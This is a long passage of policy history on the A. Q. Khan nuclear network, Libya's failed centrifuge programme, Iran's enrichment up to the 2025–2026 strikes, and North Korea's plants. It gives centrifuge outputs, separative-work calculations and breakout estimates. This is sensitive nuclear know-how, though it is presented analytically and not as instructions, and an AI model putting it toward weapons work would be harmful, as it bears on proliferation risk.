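| UF6 | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes |
| Plant to turn uranium ore concentrate into UF6 | A complete plant | A plant without the equipment for the final step |
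| Workshop for making centrifuges | A complete workshop | Much of the machinery |
| Weapon documents | Not known | Papers on designing and making a bomb |

Libya gave the IAEA detailed records of what it had paid the network, but the agency's 2008 report gives no total. One contract allows a rough estimate of the manufacturing cost. According to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, a Malaysian factory made about 15% of the components for the order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) values that work at $3.4 million. At the same rate, all the components would have cost about $23 million to make. The real figure must have been higher, because the factory made stationary parts, which are easier to make, and the middlemen wanted a profit.

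### What Libya got running

Libya first ran a single P-1 successfully in October 2000, more than three years after the machines started arriving. The IAEA's May 2004 report instead mentions two successful high-speed tests in 2002, but the earlier date fits better with Libya's statement that it began installing cascades in late 2000. Libya planned cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had completed none of them by April 2002, when it decided to move the equipment to another site for security reasons.

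Libya said it never put uranium into a centrifuge. Inspectors found the remains of at least one crashed rotor from the P-1 tests. They also found the P-2 parts still in their boxes, which supported Libya's claim that nobody had tried to assemble them.

Libya received finished centrifuges, along with a disc containing a full set of P-1 drawings and the manuals for assembling and testing the machines, yet six years after the first delivery it had not enriched any uranium. Pakistan had done so in under three years, even though its drawings were flawed and it had to build the machines itself.

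Training explains part of the difference. The network sent Libyans to courses on several continents in welding, gas handling, quality control and computer-controlled machine tools. According to Libya, nobody gave them practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. Pakistan's engineers had learned to do this by building their own prototypes, but Libya bought its machines, so its technicians had to start learning when they arrived.

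Libya also could not make the UF6 that the centrifuge plant would have needed. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, but the conversion plant it bought in the 1980s came without instructions for assembly or operation, and the supplier never delivered the part that would have made UF6. The network supplied about two tonnes of the gas. By the formulas for separative work, a plant with 10,000 P-2s making weapons-grade uranium would use that up in little more than a week.

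The rotors were the most serious gap, because a centrifuge cannot work without one. The network had decided to make the P-2s outside Pakistan, but Tradefin Engineering, a South African company, tried to make the steel rotors and failed. The same part had held up the network's customers. The network had trouble with it even though some of its members had decades of experience in the trade, and Khan had the drawings and knew people who would make almost anything for money.

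Albright and Hinderstein estimated in 2005 that, if nobody had exposed the network, Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years and then produced significant amounts of HEU. They point out that the network also offered continuing technical help. Their estimate seems optimistic, because it requires somebody to solve the rotor problem and Libya to run 10,000 of the harder machines soon after failing to complete a cascade of nine easier ones.

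Libya's programme ended with its main order half delivered, so its failure does not prove that a country cannot buy its way to enrichment. The P-1 phase is a fairer test, because Libya had complete machines for six years. They did not make up for its lack of engineers, which suggests that the official who turned Khan down in 1984 had judged the country's abilities correctly.

### Khan, Tahir and their contractors

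Much of what outsiders know about the network's division of labour comes from a statement by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). The statement relies largely on the account of Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, who had good reason to understate his own role.

Tahir took over his family's trading company in 1985 and met Khan while selling air-conditioning equipment to his laboratory. By his account, he first helped Khan with centrifuges in 1994 or 1995, when he arranged to ship two containers of used machines to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Albright and Hinderstein write that Tahir was the network's chief organiser and "money man" by the time of the Libyan order.

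Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had reportedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s and arranged for companies in Europe to make components for him. His son Urs supervised production at Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), the Malaysian factory, which had about 30 permanent staff. Another son, Marco, owned a company that supplied some of the factory's machines. Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, had worked for a German maker of vacuum equipment. Tahir alleged that Lerch tried and failed to buy materials in South Africa for Libya's workshop, although Libya had already paid.

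In South Africa, Gerhard Wisser, the German engineer who had also sold equipment to India's programme, was linked to the work at Tradefin. Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, admitted to prosecutors that he knew he was making equipment for an enrichment plant. Other workshops were in Turkey. The IAEA lists 13 countries from which companies or individuals contributed to the P-2 order.

The Malaysian police described the network as loose, with no rigid hierarchy, while Albright and Hinderstein write of leaders spread across several countries. Both descriptions are partly right. According to the IAEA, the know-how came from a single source, and intermediaries coordinated manufacture and delivery. Khan was therefore hard to replace, but the contractors were independent businessmen who could refuse a job or leave.

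This arrangement helped the network survive setbacks. When sanctions blocked Libya's first order, the network sold much of it to Iran. In 2001 Tahir planned to make parts in Turkey but took the work to Malaysia instead. The Pakistani government made Khan retire from the laboratory in March 2001, but the largest deliveries to Libya started 21 months later.

Few of the people doing the work knew what it was for. SCOPE's managers and staff said they thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry, and the police believed them. When the police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysia's nuclear experts, even they could not say with confidence that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. An investigator who found one workshop would have seen only a small piece of the business and might reasonably have thought it legal.

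The network was much weaker at the centre. A million parts from many workshops had to reach one customer, and most passed through Dubai and Tahir's hands. Tahir knew the suppliers, the buyers and the payments, and when the police questioned him he named many of the others. The network also kept using people Khan had known since the 1970s and 1980s, when Western intelligence services were already watching him. Libya's order was so large that the network had to bring in new workshops and more people who might talk.

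The network's customers were another weakness, because a government could hand over its equipment, papers and payment records whenever it decided that doing so was worth more than having a bomb.

### Why the watchers waited

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, according to Albright and Hinderstein. Urs Tinner later told Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about a shipment to Libya. He was then under investigation for smuggling, so he had a motive to present himself as an informant, but few people were better placed to know what was being shipped.

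Intelligence services had collected signs of sales to Iran and North Korea throughout the 1990s. When American officials raised the subject, Pakistan's government usually denied everything, and the Americans were unwilling or unable to show enough evidence to change its position. Albright and Hinderstein give other reasons for the long delay in acting against the network. The United States wanted other things from Pakistan and had an incomplete picture of the network. Pakistan's leaders feared that moving against Khan would disrupt their own weapons programme, which depended on his laboratory.

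Acting in 2000 would have meant confronting Pakistan with only intelligence reports, which it had dismissed before. Libya's P-2 order had barely begun, so there was little to seize. By waiting, the Americans and the British were able to seize a shipment of parts as evidence that nobody could dismiss.

But Libya received a good deal in the meantime. The last of its UF6 arrived in February 2001, the machines for its workshop late that year, and the weapon design documents at about the same time or early in 2002. The machines and the gas later went to the United States, so the delay did little lasting harm in their case. The documents were a bigger loss, because Libya could return its copy without anyone knowing how many others existed. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this the intelligence services saw as it happened.

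### The BBC China and the shopping bags

Early in 2003 the British and American governments decided to shut the network down. That autumn they followed a cargo of SCOPE centrifuge parts that Tahir had sent on from Dubai aboard a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. The German and Italian authorities helped them divert the ship to Taranto, Italy, where officials searched it on 4 October and removed five containers bound for Libya.

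The Malaysian police inventory lists thousands of aluminium casings, flanges and other stationary parts but no rotors, so nobody could have built a centrifuge from the cargo alone, although the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the ship was carrying 1,000 centrifuges. The search missed one container of P-2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004, when the Libyans reported it to the IAEA. Tahir claimed that another consignment for the workshop had gone through untouched on the same ship, and that he sent a further shipment to Libya two weeks after the seizure.

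The operation was therefore only partly successful in keeping parts from Libya, and its value lay in the evidence it provided. On 10 November, CIA and MI6 officers visited the head of the Malaysian police's Special Branch and told him about Tahir and SCOPE. On 19 December, Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme, and it asked the IAEA to verify this.

The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021) says Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, renounced the programme because he was "caught red-handed". The timing only partly supports this, because Libya had opened secret talks with Britain in March 2003, seven months before the seizure of the *BBC China*. The seizure cannot have prompted those talks, but it probably made it harder for Libya to bargain away part of its arsenal while hiding the centrifuges.

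Libya then gave up nearly everything, and the most sensitive equipment left for the United States between January and March 2004. Libyan officials handed inspectors the weapon documents, reportedly in two white plastic shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. They said they had never assessed whether the documents were any good. The IAEA called this "surprising" for a country putting so much effort into enrichment, but it found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon.

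In March 2004 the IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement. It reported the matter to the Security Council for information only and praised Libya for its cooperation. By 2008 inspections there had become routine.

### Khan on television

Pakistan had also been under growing pressure over Iran. In September 2003 the IAEA's board asked all countries to help explain where Iran's centrifuges had come from. Albright and Hinderstein say "all countries" was diplomatic code for Pakistan. President Musharraf's government still hesitated to arrest Khan, whom most Pakistanis regarded as a hero.

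Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, recalled telephoning Musharraf in early 2004 to warn him that the United States would make its information public within weeks. Powell said that "the next thing we knew", Khan was in custody. On 4 February Khan apologised on Pakistani television for selling nuclear technology and took full responsibility. He said there was "never, ever any kind of authority" from the government for what he had done. Musharraf pardoned him conditionally the next day and kept him under house arrest for five years.

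### Private business, state policy or bribery

Musharraf's government said that Khan had acted alone and for money. In January 2004 Musharraf said that the nuclear programme's scientists had moved around "with full autonomy in a secretive manner", because the programme could not have succeeded otherwise. Khan later withdrew his confession, claiming that the government had taken part in some of the sales and had forced him to deny it.

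Many specialists doubted the official version from the start. Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, said it was almost unbelievable that the military's leaders did not know. Pakistan's army was deeply involved in running the country, and Musharraf had commanded it since before he took power in 1999.

The autonomy Musharraf described explains how Khan could sell centrifuges without asking anyone, but it also means that the state had chosen not to supervise the man who controlled them. Even if no general approved a sale, the government was at least negligent.

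The evidence on whether Pakistan's government knew about the sales differs by customer, so a single answer for all of them is unlikely to be right. Albright and Hinderstein think the government was most likely to have known about the sale to North Korea, which supplied Pakistan with missiles. Khan's allegation that individual officers took bribes also concerns that sale.

Libya's order looks more like private business. Most of the manufacturing took place outside Pakistan, the money went to the network, and deliveries increased after Khan lost his post. Nobody has pointed to anything the Pakistani state gained from it. However, the 20 complete P-1s and the two P-2s came from Pakistan while Khan was still running his laboratory. Tahir told the police that Khan had spoken of sending centrifuges and UF6 to Libya by air. Somebody had to let the crates out of a guarded military site, whether under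 orders, for money or because nobody questioned Khan. The IAEA traced the route the UF6 took but could not establish where it was made.

Pakistan's government has made the question harder to settle. It would not let foreign investigators interview Khan, although it passed on written questions from the IAEA. Its secrecy is suspicious, but a government with a weapons programme to protect would have refused in any case. It did cooperate in May 2005 by sending the IAEA some centrifuge components. Samples from these helped confirm that the enriched uranium inspectors had found on Libya's equipment had come from abroad.

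### Few convictions

Pakistan questioned about 20 people connected with Khan and prosecuted none of them, according to *The A. Q. Khan network*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (Breivik and Toft, 2007). Elsewhere, police arrested Wisser and Urs Tinner in Germany, Meyer in South Africa and Lerch in Switzerland between August and November 2004. Malaysia detained Tahir, but by early 2005 it had not announced charges or let the IAEA see him.

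By February 2007 prosecutors in eight countries had charged about fifteen people with breaking export laws. Sentences in the completed cases ranged from fines to seven years in prison. Courts in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland later convicted Wisser, Lerch and the three Tinners, the last of them in 2012.

Those are few convictions for a business in which one order alone involved 13 countries. Prosecutors had to show that a defendant knew what the parts were for, and the proof was often in another country. Albright and Hinderstein found that a country's investigators sometimes did not know what investigators abroad had discovered about that country's citizens. Breivik and Toft suspect that some governments held information back to protect their intelligence sources. This secrecy had helped to expose the network, but it also made its members harder to punish.

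### Files that nobody could recall

The inspectors could count the centrifuges and ship them away, but not the designs. Libya had its P-1 drawings on one disc and similar material on the P-2 on another. The IAEA's follow-up report of August 2004, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, found that the drawings resembled early European designs and shared features with the machines in Iran.

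Investigators found that members of the network had kept their own copies of documents on making a nuclear weapon, including computer files. Some were more up to date than the document on uranium metal that Iran had received. The IAEA warned in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. Libya insisted that it had received its weapon documents only on paper, and the agency conceded that this was hard to prove or disprove.

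The files are less alarming for enrichment than they might seem, because Libya had the same drawings and could not make a cascade work. They would help a country with good engineers much more. Nobody has established how many copies there were or who has them.

### Resolution 1540

Until 2004 the main controls on nuclear exports were voluntary agreements among suppliers. The network took advantage of Malaysia's weak export controls. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires all member states to introduce and enforce national controls against trade like the network's. The United States also expanded the Proliferation Security Initiative, which it had launched with ten other countries in May 2003 to stop and search suspicious cargoes.

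The resolution filled a gap, but laws alone would not have stopped Khan, because some of his suppliers worked in countries that already belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had the relevant laws. Other countries have been slow to adopt such laws. The Dispatch cites an index by the Institute for Science and International Security for 2021 and 2022, in which only 76 countries had adequate export control legislation.

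Khan died on 10 October 2021 from complications of COVID-19.

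## Iran and North Korea without the network, 2003–2026

By 2004 Iran and North Korea could no longer buy from Khan. Iran had drawings, parts and a half-built plant at Natanz, and North Korea, if Musharraf's memoir is right, had some sample centrifuges. Both governments later built plants with thousands of centrifuges.

### From a suspension to 20%

In October 2003 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany went to Tehran and persuaded Iran's government to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. The two sides disagreed about what the suspension covered, and Iran resumed making centrifuges in June 2004. It stopped again that November under a second agreement, then restarted enrichment work in January 2006. By then its president was Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who made enrichment a matter of national pride.

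Iran lost about two years of practice with UF6 during the suspension, but other work continued. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later said that while he was talking to the Europeans, technicians were installing equipment in the Isfahan plant that turns uranium concentrate into UF6. When the suspension ended, Iran could therefore make its own UF6, which Libya never could.

In April 2006 Iran ran its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, at the Natanz pilot plant and announced that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5%. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of the AEOI, explained that earlier machines had burst because technicians had assembled them with bare hands. The microbes they left on a rotor were heavy enough to unbalance it. An experienced centrifuge builder could have told them to wear gloves, but Iran's engineers had to learn this from the machines that failed.

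After that they expanded quickly. The counts below come from IAEA reports.

| Date | Milestone | Centrifuges | Highest enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | First complete cascade | 164 | About 3.5% |
| November 2007 | 18 cascades in the main plant at Natanz | About 3,000 | Under 5% |
| February 2010 | Start of higher enrichment | One cascade of 164 for this purpose | Nearly 20% |
| November 2013 | Peak before the nuclear agreement | About 19,000 installed, 10,000 enriching | Nearly 20% |
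| January 2016 | Agreement takes effect | 5,060 enriching | 3.67% |
| April 2021 | First 60% uranium | One or two cascades for this purpose | 60% |
| May 2025 | Last count before the strikes | About 22,000 installed, 18,000 enriching | 60% |

In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. With the models Iran was then using, it would have supplied less than 2% of the fuel for one large reactor. President Barack Obama said its size was inconsistent with a peaceful programme. Iran said it wanted a protected site in case someone bombed Natanz. Both arguments have some merit, since a small plant under a mountain is a poor way to make reactor fuel, and Israel and the United States did bomb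 Natanz in 2025.

Iran also gave a civilian reason for enriching uranium to 20%. A research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes ran on 20% fuel, and talks about buying the fuel abroad had failed. But this step took Iran most of the way to weapons grade. Of every 167 uranium-238 atoms that a plant must remove to get from power-reactor fuel to 90%, it has removed about 140 by the time it reaches 20%.

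### Iran's own machines

Iran calls its copy of the P-1 the IR-1. It developed the IR-2m and IR-4 from the P-2, and the models with higher numbers are later Iranian designs. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) provides an inventory for comparing these models, based on IAEA reports from the weeks before the June 2025 strikes.

| Machine | Origin | Output, SWU a year | First test with UF6 | Installed, May 2025 |
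|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | P-1 | About 0.8 | Late 1990s | 7,260 |
| IR-2m | P-2 | 4–5 | 2009 | 7,060 |
| IR-4 | P-2 | 4–5 | 2009 | 4,321 |
| IR-6 | Later Iranian design | 6–10 | 2013 | 3,256 |
| IR-9 | Later Iranian design | 34–50 | 2021 | 1 |

Only the IR-1's figure comes from measured production, and it is well under half of the outside modellers' estimate for a P-1. Iran probably ran its machines gently to keep them from breaking, and a cascade always wastes some of the separation its machines achieve. Even with the design and more than twenty years of work, Iran was still getting only about a third of the output the design allows.

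The figure for the IR-2m and the IR-4 is an inference, since Iran Watch used the estimated output of the P-2. For the later machines, the lower figures come mostly from outside analysts and the higher ones from Iranian officials or media. Part of the disagreement may arise because Iranian officials count kilograms of UF6, while everyone else counts kilograms of the uranium in it, which would make the Iranian figures 1.47 times larger. Dividing the claim of 50 SWU for the IR-9 by 1.47 gives 34, the same as the outside estimate. The claim of 10 for the IR-6 becomes 6.8, close to the outside estimate of 6.

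Iranian officials also overstated how much of the IR-6's rotor assembly was carbon fibre. They said all of it was, but in January 2021 the IAEA verified that Iran had made metal joints for it.

The change in centrifuge design mattered more than the growth in numbers. In May 2025 the IR-1 made up 40% of the centrifuges enriching uranium, but by these figures it did only about a tenth of the enrichment work. All the machines together could supply perhaps 54,000 to 72,000 SWU a year, up to half of what one large reactor needs. Most of that capacity came from descendants of the P-2, for which the network had given Iran only incomplete drawings. In 2002 Iran's contractor switched to carbon composite, which Iran went on to use. Iran took another seven years to test the IR-2m with uranium and about four more to install a thousand of them.

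### Sanctions and a computer worm

The United Nations Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran did not stop, and the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010, including a ban on selling Iran enrichment equipment. The Council's panel of experts concluded in 2011 that sanctions were slowing the programme, but did not estimate the delay in months or years. When Meir Dagan retired as head of Israel's foreign intelligence service in January 2011, he said that Iran could not have a bomb before 2015. He credited measures taken against the programme, but did not distinguish the effect of sanctions from that of sabotage.

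Sanctions did not stop Iran from making IR-1s, since the number installed more than doubled between 2009 and 2013. Sanctions probably did more to delay the better machines, whose rotors need special materials that Iran had trouble importing.

Meanwhile, a computer worm called Stuxnet was damaging the IR-1s. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. It interfered with the equipment that set the speed of the centrifuges' motors, so the rotors kept speeding up and slowing down, which is when they tend to fail, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The attack worked gradually over months, and its makers seem to have wanted the Iranians to blame their own workmanship. Tabernero's *Qué son las centrifugadoras de Irán y por qué son importantes* makes it sound more sudden, describing a virus that took over the machines in January 2010 and ordered them to destroy themselves.

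David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created the Stuxnet worm together. He wrote that Obama administration officials estimated it had set Iran back by eighteen months to two years, though some outside experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Stuxnet had done little to slow enrichment and may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant.

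The inspectors' counts give some support to both. In May 2009 Iran was enriching uranium in 4,920 machines at the main Natanz plant. The number had fallen to 3,772 by the end of January 2010 and was back to 4,816 in early November. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010. It thought Stuxnet was a plausible cause, although IR-1s also broke often without sabotage. So the plant went about eighteen months without growing, which fits the officials' figure if Iran would otherwise have kept adding machines at its earlier pace.

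Yet the plant's output of low-enriched UF6 rose from about 80 kg a month over the year to October 2009 to about 120 kg a month in 2010, because the machines that survived were running better. Stuxnet delayed the plant's expansion much more than its production of enriched uranium. A worm of this kind is also less effective a second time, because after its discovery the Iranians knew that sabotage had caused some of their rotor failures.

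### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

In July 2015 Iran and six major powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched UF6, and to enrich only at Natanz, with 5,060 IR-1s. It kept another 1,044 at Fordow but could not use them for uranium. It could use advanced machines only for research. In exchange the other parties lifted sanctions. The American government estimated that under these limits Iran would need at least a year to make enough HEU for a bomb, up from two or three months.

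This delay applied to a dash for a bomb, so it is not directly comparable with the delay from Stuxnet, but it was easier to check. Inspectors watched Iran remove about 13,000 centrifuges and send most of its enriched uranium to Russia. They also gained oversight of the manufacture of centrifuge parts, which no export control had ever given them. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after ten or fifteen years, that research on better centrifuges could continue, and that most of the surplus machines went into storage and could be reinstalled.

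President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. It resumed enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021. In February it ended the inspectors' oversight of centrifuge manufacture, so the IAEA could no longer count the machines Iran was making, only those in declared plants.

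On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel. Intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that restoring production could take at least nine months. Within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. The estimate may have been right about the damaged hall, but Iran did not need the whole hall to reach 60%, because it used a small number of machines fed with uranium it had already enriched.

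At 60% enrichment, a plant has removed about 163 of the 167 atoms that must be removed to turn reactor fuel into weapons material. Iran said it decided to enrich to this level in response to the sabotage, but it had no evident civilian use for so much uranium of this grade. According to The Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters summary from October 2026, no other country has enriched uranium to this level without producing nuclear weapons, but the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme in Iran before the strikes of 2025.

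### Twelve days in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran told the agency that it was opening a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Israel attacked Iran the next morning. American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

The attacks destroyed the above-ground pilot plant at Natanz and at least badly damaged the underground plants there and at Fordow. Estimates of the delay varied with who made them:

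- Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, estimated a delay of a few months in a preliminary report that leaked within days.
- John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.
- The Pentagon's spokesman gave a delay of one to two years in early July and thought it was probably nearer two.
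- Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran could have a few cascades enriching again within months.

The officials were partly answering different questions. Rebuilding a plant with thousands of machines would take years, while setting up a few cascades in a tunnel would take much less time. Grossi's estimate is more relevant to a bomb because of the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began, enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further.

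By the formulas for separative work, using all of it to make 90% enriched uranium would take about 560 separative work units (SWU), if the waste were left at 20% uranium-235. Making the same amount from natural uranium would take nearly 49,000 SWU. Iran had therefore done about 99% of the enrichment work before the bombing began, and a few hundred of its better centrifuges could do the rest in months. This assumes that the uranium is intact and within reach, and that Iran still has working centrifuges and somewhere to run them. Iran would still have to make a weapon afterward.

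Inspectors could have settled some of these questions, but Iran kept them out of the bombed sites. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had spared. By then, Britain, France and Germany had brought back the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted.

### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators were still holding indirect talks in Geneva in mid-February 2026, with Grossi advising on inspections. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). On 2 March the IAEA (2026) had no indication that strikes in the new war had hit any nuclear facility. Later strikes did, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran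 to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* confirms, but most of the known enrichment capacity was already out of action.

The heavy fighting wound down in April, but the two sides had still not made peace by the end of November. In October the American vice president, JD Vance, demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity. It is unclear what that would mean, because as far as anyone knows Iran is not enriching at all. A month later Trump suggested that he did not need a deal.

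Estimates of how far this second war set Iran back are harder to find than those for the first. In August the Israeli report *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (ynet, 2026) cited experts who thought that much of Iran's capability had survived and that Iran could make a bomb in less than a year. The time Iran still needs depends mainly on uranium it made before June 2025, so this estimate is weak evidence of how far the war set Iran back.

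### What is known about Iran at the end of 2026

The latest reports, from November 2026, can be divided fairly clearly into what inspectors once verified, what officials and analysts infer, and what they cannot find out.

| Subject | Verified or observed | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Severe damage at all three plants that were operating in June 2025 | Both underground plants are out of action | The exact location and status of the fourth plant, at Isfahan |
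| Centrifuges | About 22,000 installed in May 2025 | Others may exist that inspectors never counted | How many survive, and where |
| Enriched uranium | Before the strikes, by the IAEA's estimate, 440.9 kg at up to 60% and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels | Just over 200 kg of the 60% uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan, and some is at Natanz | How much survived, and whether Iran has moved any |

The centrifuges are the least certain of these. Even before the strikes, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA did not know how many Iran had. The May 2025 figure covers only machines installed in three declared plants, where the bombing was heaviest. It excludes any that Iran had made since early 2021 and put in storage. In October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. Even Israel does not claim that Iran is enriching now, although a hidden cascade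 would be hard to detect.

Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed just over 200 kg of uranium was at Isfahan, though its inspectors had not been there. By the IAEA's yardstick, that would be enough for four or five weapons. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) describes a CNN report that Iran has since collapsed tunnels and mined the approaches to the material. American intelligence sources thought this would make the uranium harder to remove or destroy, and could help Iran claim that it cannot reach the stock either. But ynet reported two months later that American intelligence still considered the Isfahan stock accessible. The two reports are compatible if the tunnels are blocked well enough to stop a raid but not a crew with excavators and plenty of time.

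The new plant at Isfahan worries the inspectors most. Diplomats say it is in the same tunnel network, which the bombing seems to have left largely unharmed. In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The agency does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material. It may be an empty hall, or it may be the one place where Iran's surviving uranium and an enrichment plant are close together.

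Two other sites have attracted attention, though the evidence about them is weaker. Satellite images show heavy construction in 2026 at a mountain near Natanz that analysts call Pickaxe. Hindustan Times' *Construction of new underground facility underway near Iran's Isfahan, satellite images show* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, could neither confirm nor deny claims that Iran had moved centrifuges there. Late in November the Institute for Science and International Security published images of another tunnel complex, at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute called the pace of work unusual and could not rule out a nuclear purpose, but thought the site might equally be for missiles or other weapons. Gulf News' *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* (2026) notes that nothing in the assessment links the uranium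 to the site.

Inspectors could resolve much of this in a few visits. The IAEA stopped all fieldwork in Iran in February and resumed it at the start of June, only at the Bushehr power reactor (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors visited Bushehr twice in the three months to mid-November and went to no other site, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Before June 2025, they had inspected Iranian sites almost every day.

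Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. His government argues that it does not owe full access while under threat of attack, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for bombing. The American government made its position harder to defend that month by offering $20 million for information on the programme, which let Iran argue that any inspector might be tempted to spy.

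*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports a joint statement in which the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical reason prevented a visit by inspectors. Iran understandably fears that inspectors' findings would guide the next strike. It would also have reason to keep them out if it were hiding something, so its refusal is poor evidence either way.

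The strikes destroyed far more machines than Stuxnet did, but they also ended the arrangement that let outsiders count the rest. Shortly before the first bombs fell, Iran Watch described Iran's skill in centrifuge design as "an acquisition of knowledge that cannot be reversed". Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025, so some of that skill is gone. But the industry that built 22,000 centrifuges employed many more people, and most of them are probably still alive.

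### Two thousand centrifuges at Yongbyon

North Korea chose to reveal its centrifuges. On 12 November 2010 its officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and two colleagues from Stanford University to a building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. They looked down through an observation window at two long halls of centrifuges in neat rows, and then saw a modern control room. Hecker, who had expected a few small cascades at most, called the sight "stunning".

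He reported seeing the rows of machines, the piping and the control panels. His hosts told him that there were 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, that the plant could produce 8,000 SWU a year, and that it was already making uranium enriched to 3.5% for a small power reactor under construction nearby. He could not confirm that the plant was running.

The numbers Hecker heard were at least consistent with each other. An output of 8,000 SWU from 2,000 machines is 4 SWU each, far too much for a P-1 and about right for a P-2. Hecker concluded that the machines were probably P-2s, which fits what Musharraf said Khan had supplied. Hecker also estimated that a plant of this size, if rearranged, could make up to 40 kg of HEU a year. The standard formulas give about 41 kg, since a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 193 SWU.

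Hecker's hosts at Yongbyon said that construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. Hecker did not believe that anyone could go from nothing to 2,000 centrifuges in nineteen months. He inferred that North Korea had developed the machines over many years at another site, which his visit did not identify, and then moved or copied them. By 2008, American officials had reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on documents that North Korea had handed over, which also suggested that the work had begun before 2009.

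North Korea enlarged the building twice. Satellite images from 2013 showed a roof twice as large as before, and in 2021 an extension appeared that analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California thought could hold another 1,000 centrifuges. They based this on the extension's floor area because they could not see inside.

### Kangson and the photographs

In 2018 researchers at Middlebury and the journalist Ankit Panda identified a large hall at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang, as a second enrichment plant. American intelligence had reportedly suspected the site for years. The evidence was circumstantial: the size of the hall, the security around it, and a roof that stayed free of snow, which suggested the building was warm inside. Olli Heinonen, formerly of the IAEA, looked at the same images and thought the hall was more likely a workshop for making centrifuge parts, because he saw no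 sign of the equipment and traffic he would expect at a plant that handled UF6.

On 13 September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between long rows of centrifuges, without naming the site. Kim called for more centrifuges and for a new type of machine. Two months later Grossi told the IAEA's board that the halls in the photographs were consistent with the main building at Kangson and a new annex beside it. His assessment did much to settle the argument with Heinonen, but it rests on comparing photographs that the North Korean government chose to publish with the outline of a building in satellite images.

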